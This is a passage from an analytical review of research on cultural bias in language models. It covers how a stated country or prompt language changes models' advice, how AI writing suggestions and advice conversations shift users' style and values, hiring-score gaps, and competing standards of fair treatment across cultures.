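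Advice and survey questions can be matched more closely. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 survey questions to Claude Sonnet, each both directly and as a request for advice. It would be even better to ask people in each country for their own advice on the dilemmas and rate it in the same way as the models'.

Without such data, the judges' scores are more informative than the gaps. The published figures imply an average score of about 4.3 for the prompt about the wife's career and 3.1 for the one about the manager. The contrast between marriage and work therefore remains without the anchors, though it is only a little over half as large. It may not reflect deference, because the prompt about the manager warns that objecting could seriously damage the user's career, and advice to be careful may be meant to protect the user's own interests.

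### Language or country?

Stating the country in English lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.71, while using the local language without a country lowered it to 3.94. In China and Mexico, the local language changed the score little, and stating the country lowered it by about half a point more. In India, Hindi alone lowered the score by more than a point, to 3.15, and adding the country made only a small further difference. For Germany, stating the country raised the English score to 4.40, so naming a country doesn't always make the advice more collectivist.

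For Japan, the comparison between prompts doesn't depend on the country's anchors. When users said in English that they were from Japan, the advice scored 3.50, the same as for China and Mexico and well below Germany. Saying "I am from Japan" therefore made the models' advice less individualist. The audit did not measure what Japanese people would want to be told, so it can't establish whether this reflects an outdated stereotype.

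Jeripity Venkata isolated the effect of language by comparing the two versions that state the country, one in English and one in the local language. Claude's score was 0.144 lower in the local language, meaning its advice was more collectivist. Gemini's score was 0.139 higher, meaning its advice was more individualist. GPT-5.4's score was 0.094 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

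These shifts are small. If one judge changes a rating by one point, the answer's score changes by 0.5, so a shift of 0.14 is equivalent to one judge doing so in about 28% of the answers. After a correction for testing three models, Claude's p-value of 0.017 would narrowly miss the usual threshold and Gemini's 0.034 would clearly miss it. The audit describes GPT-5.4 as insensitive to language, but GPT-5.4's shift was in the same direction as Gemini's and two thirds as large. Jeripity Venkata ran each prompt once and used Google Translate for the prompts, so some of the differences may come from the translations. Still, the opposite signs for Claude and Gemini are a good reason not to assume that using a user's own language brings the advice closer to local values, since with Gemini it may move the advice further away.

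### The same comparison with survey questions

Larger studies using survey questions also find that a stated country usually affects models' answers more than the prompt language does. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models in late 2024 and April 2025 on 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey. They used eleven languages, each paired with one country, and native-speaking volunteers checked the translations. With four kinds of prompt and twelve runs of each, they collected 332,640 answers.

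Both the prompt's language and the named culture changed the answers, but naming the culture did more to bring them closer to those of people in that country. Naming the culture in the country's own language worked no better than naming it in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers remained closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The prompts told the model to reply as, for example, an Egyptian person, which is a stronger instruction than a user's remark about where she lives.

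Japan's place in that group is consistent with one result of the advice audit. English advice with no country stated scored 4.23, close to Japan's average anchor of 4.11, and naming Japan moved the score further away, to 3.50. Given the problems with the anchors, this is only a hint that a model's default advice may suit people in a country better than the advice it gives when that country is named.

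The prompt language strongly affected whether the models answered at all. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that GPT-4, when told to reply as a human, gave a usable answer to 91% of the questions in English but only 36% in Persian. The wording of a question can also differ between languages. One English item is about "having casual sex", while the official Arabic version is about sex outside marriage, so different answers to the two do not necessarily mean that a model's values changed with the language.

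Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used newer models and a prompt closer to what a user might write. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. One version of the prompt used only the local language, and another added that the user was from the country. They measured how far each answer moved from the model's answer in English, and whether it moved closer to the answers of people in that country. Both measures use a range of 0 to 1, and a positive gain means a closer match to those people's answers.

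| Model | Movement, language only | Movement, user's country added | Gain, language only | Gain, user's country added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | −0.005 | +0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | −0.010 | +0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | +0.012 | +0.038 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | −0.034 | −0.007 |

Changing only the prompt language shifted the answers almost as much as changing the language and stating the country, but it made the match with human answers slightly worse in three of the four models. Adding the country improved the match a little. The models' English answers differed from the human answers by 0.31 to 0.37, and even Gemini's improvement, the largest, reduced that difference by only about a tenth. Gemini also left about a fifth of the questions unanswered when the country was added.

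The distance could never have fallen to zero, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the spread of human answers. If 62% of a country's people say yes and 38% say no, a model that says yes is still 0.38 away. But the distance could have fallen further than it did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer, its gain was 0.073, about ten times as large as when it was told only where the user was from.

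GPT-5.4 therefore has knowledge about countries, but when a user mentions a country, it mostly doesn't apply that knowledge to its own answers. That may be reasonable, since a user who says where she lives has not asked for the majority opinion there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues) describes a similar pattern for language. Models often give English-centric answers even when they write in another language, and do much better when the prompt states the cultural context.

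### Who has to explain their customs

Some users have to explain more than others if a model needs the context spelled out. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. They had a language model turn customs from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles, into situations, each with a question. In one, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan with several errors. According to the Atlas, people there generally avoid direct criticism, so the matching advice is to point out the errors indirectly.

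Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, answered with different amounts of context. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom, and people who checked a sample agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of advice that matched when the models answered in their own words.

| Context in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
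|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Custom | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and the opposite custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

With no context, the advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of other countries, depending on the model. Naming the country cut the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. A Thai user who doesn't say where she lives is therefore more likely than an American to get advice that doesn't suit her workplace.

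Stating the country is often not enough. Gemma's advice matched the local custom in 63% of cases when the prompt stated only the country and in 93% when it also described the custom. Describing the custom without the country worked less well than stating both, especially when the custom differed from the model's usual advice. Outside the English-speaking countries, the models followed such customs in 61% to 67% of cases without the country and in 88% to 92% with it. Users whose customs differ from the model's usual advice get the best results by stating both, but they have to know to do so.

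Multiple-choice tests miss much of the problem. When the country was named, the models chose the matching advice from two options in 76% to 87% of cases, but produced it themselves in only 58% to 75%.

The last row of the table shows a danger in relying on users' explanations. When the prompt named the country but described the opposite of its custom, the models mostly followed the false description. Arif and colleagues treat this as an error, which it clearly is if the description comes from an unreliable web page, but less clearly if a user is describing her own circumstances. A Thai employee who says that people in her office criticise each other openly may be right about her office, and if she is, a model that relied on a national profile instead would give her worse advice. The benchmark can't separate these cases because it counts only the documented custom as correct.

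All three models are fairly small and open, so the percentages may be higher for the leading commercial models. The Atlas also gives one custom per situation for a whole country, although practice varies between regions and families.

### Writing in a language and imitating its speakers

Researchers sometimes avoid translation by telling a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language. In August 2026, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether this produces the same advice as answering in that language, in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online advice forum and used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. For each of twelve languages other than English, each model answered once in that language and once in English as a "native speaker". Won and Hu translated the first set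 of answers into English before comparing the two sets.

The imitated native speakers used more friendly and sociable words than the models writing in the language itself, but their advice was less concrete, showed less concern for the other person's feelings and gave less help with planning what to do. When choosing a course of action, the imitated speakers favoured confrontation more often, while the models writing in the language more often preferred a less direct approach.

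One user asked about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. Answering in English as an imagined Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

Won and Hu didn't compare either set of answers with advice from real speakers, so the Korean answer can't be called more authentic just because it sounds closer to common ideas about Korean manners. They also caution against treating the results as evidence about language communities. Translation may have made the answers more formal. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who wants to know what advice an app gives Korean speakers has to test it in Korean.

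The differences also varied between languages. For concreteness and attention to feelings, they were smaller in Japanese, Korean and Chinese than in several Romance and Germanic languages. A study that used the shortcut could therefore find differences between languages that come partly from the shortcut.

### Do models switch cultures as bilingual people do?

Language would be a more useful cue if it changed a model's answers in the way that culture changes people's. Hu, Peng and colleagues (January 2026) tested for this pattern in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* by giving psychological tasks in English and Chinese to an American model, GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. For the drawing tasks, they used image generators from the same companies. Each model completed each task 100 times in each language.

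The tasks came from research on differences between East Asians and North Americans. One was to choose which two of "seagull", "sky" and "dog" go together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, where it is found, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. Other tasks involved drawing a landscape, explaining why an employee is always late, and describing an ideal emotional state.

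The eight tasks produced 18 comparisons with human results. Switching between English and Chinese reproduced the human pattern in eight comparisons, and switching between the American and the Chinese model reproduced it in seven. Only one comparison, which measured how far a model blamed the group or the situation for the employee's lateness, showed the human pattern with both switches. Some effects were the opposite of the human pattern. For example, people from East Asia usually pay more attention to context, but on one measure of this, English prompts produced more attention to context than Chinese prompts did.

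Hu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "machine culture" of their own, an unstable mixture that doesn't correspond to any human culture. The results support the claim that it is unstable, but one American and one Chinese text model are too few to show an effect of national origin. Both are also well behind the best models of late 2026. On some emotional tasks, the models gave almost uniformly cheerful answers, which the researchers attribute to training for helpfulness. Changing the prompt language can have little effect on a model that always describes the same ideal state.

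### Claude in twenty languages

All these experiments use questions that researchers wrote or selected, whereas records of real conversations show how models respond to users' own questions. In July 2026, several news outlets reported on such records from Claude. In *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, Tran (2026) suggested that people who want a friendlier tone might change their language settings. The article's subheading described Claude in Arabic as warmer than "other language models", but the original research, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, compared only three Claude models, in the 20 languages most used on Claude's website.

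Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which the user asked for something subjective. The Decoder reports that they came from two weeks in May 2026. For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values its reply expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then condensed the values into four axes, based on which ones tend to occur together. The axes are deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (a polished, confident answer).

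The balance between warmth and rigour varied most between languages. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, through polite phrasing, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It expressed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

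The sample is large enough to detect small differences, and the requests came from real users. But people who write in Hindi may differ in many ways from those who write in Russian. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, though other differences could remain. Claude also did the labelling in every language. If it counts a routine courtesy in Hindi as warmth, the reply will appear warmer than it would to a Hindi speaker. Language is an imprecise guide to country, since someone who writes in Arabic may live in Cairo or in Paris.

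The four axes together account for 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and none of them runs from family duty to independence. Claude could warmly advise the woman with the job offer either to stay with her father or to leave. The low individualism score for Hindi in the advice audit may therefore be unrelated to the warmth in these conversations.

Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences or how they affect users. Researchers could easily test the business-plan example by submitting the same plan in both languages, with no other information about the user, and asking bilingual readers which reply makes the plan sound better.

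## Effects on users and on people the model assesses

A reply that changes with the user's language or country has no effect until somebody acts on it. The woman with the job offer chose to consult the counselling app, and she can argue with its advice, ask a friend or ignore it. The model's leanings can harm her only by changing what she thinks, writes or decides. Her father has no such choice about the care agency's software, and he can be harmed without anyone changing their mind, because the agency may act directly on the software's rating.

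### A conversation with a "thinking partner"

The most direct evidence about users' values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026), a preregistered experiment with 200 adults in the United States. Each participant read three real requests for advice from Reddit, all of which set someone's own interests against their duties to others. In one, a 23-year-old who pays half the household's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has just signed a tenancy agreement two hours away. After reading each request, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

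Only the second request involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the model to be a "thinking partner" that helps people reason but never recommends an action or argues for a value. The remaining 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text in the same chat window and could not reply. The researchers produced this text from the three models' restatements of points already in the request. Everyone read AI-written text, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading it.

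The questionnaire was a newer version of Schwartz's, with 57 portraits rated on a six-point scale. Rahman and colleagues divided it into three sets of 19, so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. In a separate test with 100 people, scores from different sets had an average correlation of 0.79. The main result is a single score:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

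Each term is the average rating for a group of Schwartz values: openness (such as self-direction), self-enhancement (such as power), conservation (such as tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and the wider world). The multipliers 4 and 3 are the numbers of portraits in the two personal groups. If someone rates three of those seven portraits one point higher and changes nothing else, the score rises by 3/7, or about 0.43.

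Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 among people who talked with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Dividing these figures by the standard deviation of the scores before the conversation (0.837) gives effect sizes of d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, which are small to medium by the usual convention. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, as participants gave more importance to success and influence. Their uncorrected ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

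After the third request, which nobody discussed with AI, the conversation groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and 0.08, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The effect of conversation had therefore largely disappeared by the next task. Scores in the three conversation groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27, while the control group's score rose by another 0.11, about a third of the narrowing. The published figures imply that the conversation groups kept roughly half of their original rise. Perhaps reading several such dilemmas moves everyone towards personal focus, and talking about one only speeds this up. Reading AI text might also have moved the control group. A further group that saw no AI text would help to distinguish these explanations.

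The conversation groups also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second request, and they had to put their thoughts into words while the control group only read. Either difference could have changed their answers. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the Western leaning of commercial models, which would fit the individualist advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because they did not measure which values the models' messages expressed, and the participants who borrowed most from their conversations did not shift more than others.

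The researchers did not score which side the advice took, so we also don't know whether more participants told the 23-year-old to move out. Participants did reuse material from their conversations. The share of words in their advice that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own conversation than for someone else's conversation with the same model about the same request.

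A sample from one country also cannot show what would happen elsewhere. An Indian user might shift further than an American because the model's considerations are less familiar to her, or she might reject them for the same reason. The model might also raise different considerations if it knew where she lived. The participants were all advising strangers, whereas the woman with the job offer would be discussing her own father. If the same effect occurred in her case, its short duration would protect her only if she waited for it to fade before deciding, and she could accept the job by email sooner than that.

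### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

Experiments that compare users in different countries have mostly studied writing tools and measured style more than values. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half of the participants (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

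| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians' average time per text | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Americans' average time per text | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

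Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. On emails written with the model's suggestions, it did barely better than answering "Indian" every time, which would have been right in 55% of cases. Indians also relied more on the model, whose suggestions supplied 53% of their text on average, compared with 42% for Americans.

It is less certain that the writing became more Western. Texts also became more similar within each country, as would happen if everyone accepted the same stock phrases. To find the direction, the researchers compared texts written with suggestions in one country with texts written without them in the other. Suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans towards Indians' (d = 0.12), but the researchers did not test whether these two effects differed reliably.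 The similarity tests also exaggerate the certainty of the results because they treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although all the texts came from 118 people.

Two other findings suggest that the shift was toward Western writing. With AI suggestions, Indians' vocabulary became about as varied as Americans', which hardly changed. The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival, and pizza or sushi for food. Most Indian writers ignored these suggestions. Three of 24 wrote about Christmas without AI and five of 36 with it, almost the same proportion. The change was easier to see in the descriptions. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with their family at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote of a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

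Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in one session and did not ask participants to write again without suggestions. The results therefore show what people submit while the tool is on, but not whether it changes how they write afterwards.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) used similar tasks with 73 Indians and 76 Americans. The Indians again relied more on the suggestions, which made up 44% of their text and 18% of the Americans'. Some participants first saw a chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers had made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions.

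Suggestions made up 24% of the text among people who saw the chart without first answering the questions themselves, compared with 36% among people who saw no chart. Two other versions of the chart, including one that compared the model's answers with the participant's own, had no statistically reliable effect. Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart, so participants were probably not rejecting particular values. The chart may have reduced their use of suggestions by reminding them that the text came from a source with a point of view.

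The second follow-up let people write in their own languages. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, each of whom wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor. They wrote the first without AI and could edit a complete draft for each of the other two. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite requests. The researchers counted these softening phrases per 100 words and compared each person's later emails with their first.

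| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people kept most of the draft. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the finished emails came from it, so the emails had roughly the draft's style whoever sent them. This would explain why Americans changed most with the deferential draft, which differed most from how they write, even if they were no more open to its influence. Either way, a Japanese employee who accepts a direct draft sends the boss an unusually blunt email.

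GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the candidate drafts from English and Japanese prompts. Drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 softening phrases per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for drafts from English prompts. Changing the prompt language can therefore change the draft, most of which ends up in the email.

The effect will usually be smaller in practice, because Sakai and colleagues chose the most contrasting drafts. They also excluded people who had not generated both drafts, which removed 50 of the 139 Americans but only three of the 89 Japanese. Like the earlier experiments, this one lasted a single session, and no real supervisor read the emails.

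### The missing experiment across countries

No published experiment appears to have varied a model's cultural settings and measured how users' values or decisions changed in several countries. The closest, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), varied how human the chatbot seemed. In this study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The system prompt made the model either warm and sociable or factual. Separately, the researchers either gave it a human name, an informal tone and varying response times, or made its design more machine-like.

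The most humanlike version led users to write more, but in a game with real stakes they did not entrust it with more points than the least humanlike version. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese users reported less trust when it had the humanlike design without the sociable manner. These country results are exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, but they are a reason not to assume that changing the system prompt will affect Japanese users as it affects Americans. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not give the model different cultural values or test whether users' own values changed.

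Two smaller studies varied cultural instructions, but they measured approval. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five American work emails into Japanese using three different prompts, one of which explained Japanese business norms. Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated the tone and how likely they would be to comply with the request. The researchers conclude that culturally tailored prompts can improve cultural fit. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), groups of 18 Chinese or Belgian participants judged whether robot touches that a model had designed for one culture or the other would be appropriate. People can approve of a reply without being changed by it, and Rahman and colleagues found that participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far their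 values shifted.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could repeat the one by Rahman and colleagues in India, Japan and Brazil, giving the model different roles or country instructions and adding a group that never sees AI text. They would also need to score the advice participants write and retest the participants a week later.

### How a preference for a style becomes a gap between groups

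A model can disadvantage people it rates without knowing which group they belong to. Suppose that hiring software passes 60% of applicants who write individualist cover letters to the next round, but only 30% of equally qualified applicants who write collectivist ones. In group A, 70% of applicants write individualist letters, and in group B 30% do. All these numbers are invented. The pass rates are then

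group A: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

group B: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%

Group B's pass rate is 0.76 times group A's (39/51). If the developer changes the one line of the system prompt that assigns the model's role, and the model then no longer prefers either style, the two groups pass at the same rate and the ratio is 1.

The 12-percentage-point gap is the difference in writing habits (40 points) multiplied by the difference in pass rates (30 points, or 0.3). The ratio of the two groups' pass rates also depends on how strict the screening is. If the software passed 35% of individualist letters and 5% of collectivist ones, the gap would still be 12 points, but the groups would pass at 26% and 14%, a ratio of 0.54. The same preference therefore creates a larger relative disadvantage at an employer that rejects most applicants.

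Style can still affect who passes when the ratio is 1. If half of each group wrote individualist letters and half wrote collectivist ones, both groups would pass at 45%, but applicants who wrote collectivist letters would have half the chance of those who wrote individualist ones.

### Which parts of the example researchers have measured

Researchers have measured something close to most steps in this example, but never all of them for the same applicants. The unaided texts in the writing experiments show that groups can differ in style. Agarwal and colleagues' classifier could usually distinguish Indian from American writers, and Japanese employees used more softening phrases than Americans did. Neither result shows how many people in a group write individualist cover letters, so the 70% and 30% in the example don't correspond to any measurement.

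Khan and colleagues showed that the role assigned to a model can change its average ratings of individualist and collectivist letters. They did not convert the ratings into pass rates, so the 60% and 30% pass rates are guesses. The assumption that another role would completely remove the model's preference is also a guess.

In one study, models also scored real job seekers in India lower than those in the United Kingdom and Ireland. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded practice interviews with 100 people from each group and removed names and places from the transcripts. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both told to act as recruiters, rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. Median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian candidates and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the others. An employer that required a score of at least 3 would have rejected at least half of the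 Indian candidates.

After Rao and colleagues adjusted for features such as sentence length and vocabulary, a gap of 0.44 points in hireability remained between the Indian candidates and the others. But the Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the others were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The others had English as their first language, and the transcription software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. No human recruiters rated the same interviews, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in the answers. When the researchers put different Indian names into the same transcripts to suggest another gender, caste or region, the scores did not change reliably. If the models were biased, the bias was probably triggered by how candidates spoke or what they said, so an employer couldn't remove it by hiding names.

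Many employers would have a person make the final decision, but that person may not correct the model's preference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with help from simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants picked white and non-white candidates equally often without AI or with neutral AI, but their choices mirrored the bias when the recommendations were racially biased (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). The experiment concerned race, and people might respond differently to a preference for a writing style. They might find such a preference harder to notice, because a low rating for a collectivist letter can look like a judgement of quality.

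If recruiters in the invented example follow the model in half of the cases and pass 45% of each group in the other half, group A's rate becomes 48% and group B's 42%, which raises the ratio to 0.88. Human review reduces the gap here only because the recruiters often disregard the model and favor neither group themselves. A case worker at the care agency would help the father only under similar conditions.

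None of these studies followed applicants to a real job offer, the stage where an employer's legal duties are most pressing. Applicants' letters may also change when they use AI to write them. If writing suggestions raised the share of individualist letters in group B from 30% to 50%, its pass rate would rise from 39% to 45%, and the ratio from 0.76 to 0.88. An employer who checked only the ratio would see an improvement, but only the applicants' letters would have changed, and the model would still favor individualist letters as strongly as before.

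## Which differences in treatment are fair

Pass rates alone can't show whether hiring software is fair, and personal advice has no pass rates to compare. If a model tells one woman to put her career first and another to put her family first, it may be biased, or it may be giving good advice to two different people. We need a standard of fair treatment to decide which is true, and at least five are plausible.

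They lead to different replies even to an ordinary question. Suppose a 27-year-old woman's parents have introduced her to the son of family friends. She has met him four times and likes him well enough, and both families expect an answer by Sunday. She asks a chat assistant whether to marry him. An arranged marriage is not a forced one, and nothing in her message suggests that she couldn't refuse, though that remains possible.

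### Five standards for one marriage proposal

The simplest standard is that everyone who sends this message gets the same answer. Nobody then gets advice based on a guess about their nationality, and a British woman with Pakistani parents doesn't get a reply that stresses duty more than her neighbour's does. Developers can also check this easily by changing the country and comparing the replies. But unless someone chooses the shared answer, users get the model's cultural default, which is usually Western. Everyone might be told "Wait until you fall in love", for example, which would be of little use to a woman whose friends all met their husbands through their parents.

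A model could instead give advice that fits the values where she lives. Her standing with her relatives, her chances of living alone and her prospects if the marriage fails all depend on where she is, and advice that ignores them is poor even if every user gets the same advice. Where most marriages are arranged, the model might treat the introduction as normal and help her judge the man and his family. However, local values are often those of the people who already have the most influence. A woman may ask a chatbot instead of her aunt because she knows what her aunt would tell her.

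Perhaps only her own values should count. If she trusts her parents' judgement more than romance, the model helps her decide on those terms, and if she has always wanted to choose for herself, it helps her decline. She will have to live with the decision, and the model needs no theory of her culture. But her message doesn't reveal her values, so the model must ask about them or guess from her name or language, and guessing brings the stereotype back. Her answer may also reflect the pressure she is under, for example if she says she wants whatever makes her parents happy. This standard also helps little when a model assesses people. The father who needs care and the daughter with the job offer may have opposite values, and the care agency's rating can't reflect both.

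A fourth possibility is to adapt to local values but keep human rights as a floor. Article 16 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows marriage only with the free and full consent of both spouses. The model could vary how much weight it gives to the parents' opinion, but in every country it would make sure she knows she may refuse, and it would never advise her to give in to threats. This protects the users for whom local values are most dangerous. It doesn't settle much else, because most disagreement about this proposal is over advice that the floor permits. Consent also comes in degrees. A daughter who would lose her home by refusing is only formally free to refuse, and whoever decides whether her agreement counts as consent will rely on their own values.

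The last standard concerns who decides. Developers could invite women who accepted such matches, women who refused, and parents, from several countries, to agree on what the model may assume and when it should ask. People have more reason to accept a rule they dislike if they helped make it. The panel would set a policy for replying to the woman with the proposal, such as asking whether she feels free to refuse before discussing the man, rather than decide her case. Who sits on the panel matters a great deal, because community organisations may not speak for the women who left. A majority can also vote for a rule that sacrifices a minority, so a fair procedure probably also needs to protect basic rights that the panel cannot override.

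### When only the country changes

Now suppose two women send the same message, except that one adds "I am from India" and the other "I am from Sweden". Let a be the advice each woman gets and v the advice that fits local values in her country. Giving everyone the same answer means that

a(India) = a(Sweden)

while fitting local values means that

a(India) = v(India) and a(Sweden) = v(Sweden)

All three equations can hold only if v(India) = v(Sweden), that is, if the same advice suits both countries. Otherwise, however well a model is engineered, it must either change its advice and treat the two women unequally, or keep the same advice and fail to fit at least one of the two cultures.

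Current models already change their advice when a user states a country. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the advice became less individualist on average. A model can also fail both standards at once. Naming Japan, for example, changed the advice and may have moved it away from local values.

A weaker version of equal treatment, which requires only that the same rule apply to everybody, avoids part of the conflict. A doctor who adjusts doses to patients' weights follows one rule, even though the doses differ. If "I am from India" reveals something relevant about the woman's situation, a model that uses it is also applying one rule to everybody. Whether using it is fair therefore depends largely on how much a person's country reveals about her.

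### What a country reveals about a person

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this at Ghent University with the European Social Survey. They used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024. The questions covered trust, politics, climate change and gay rights, and included the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz values. Ten models answered each question 20 times in English, and the researchers took each model's most common answer. (Two of the ten are the same Mistral model at different reasoning settings.) For each question, they scored how close each person was to each model:

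alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and averaged the scores over the questions that all the models had answered.

Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.0896 between their averages. On questions with six options, that gap amounts to a difference of one step on about half of the questions. The largest gap for any single social characteristic was 0.051, between Protestants, the religious group closest to the models, and Muslims, the furthest. The gap between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their household's income was 0.0385. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had about the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

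Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual alignment for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. That was about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics explained together. This is a point in favour of cultural adaptation, despite the paper's title.

But most of the variation is within countries. If country explains 27.8% of the variance, the typical spread of scores inside a country is √(1 − 0.278) = 0.85 times the spread in the whole sample. For Mistral Large it is 0.96 times. Even with country and all 15 social characteristics, the best prediction left 57% of the variance unexplained. Some of this must be noise in survey answers, but much of it is presumably real disagreement between people with similar recorded characteristics.

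These percentages describe how close people's answers are to a model's, not what people value. If a model answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 both get a score of 0.6, although they disagree completely. Country might therefore explain more or less of people's values than it does of their alignment. The study also covers only Europe and Israel, and differences between continents may be larger. It leaves out eight questions, mostly about controversial subjects or particular institutions, because some models refused to answer them.

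On the Schwartz portraits alone, country explained much less than when the broader questions were included, both in absolute terms and compared with the social characteristics. This was true for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions partly capture a country's political climate and media. This suggests that the country of the woman with the proposal may be a better guide to people's opinions on particular issues than to how much tradition means to her.

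The models were also closer to people with more education and higher incomes, and closer to non-religious people than to religious ones. Telling a model to answer for Sweden would do little to bring its answers closer to the views of a poor, religious Swede.

### When a custom conflicts with a preference

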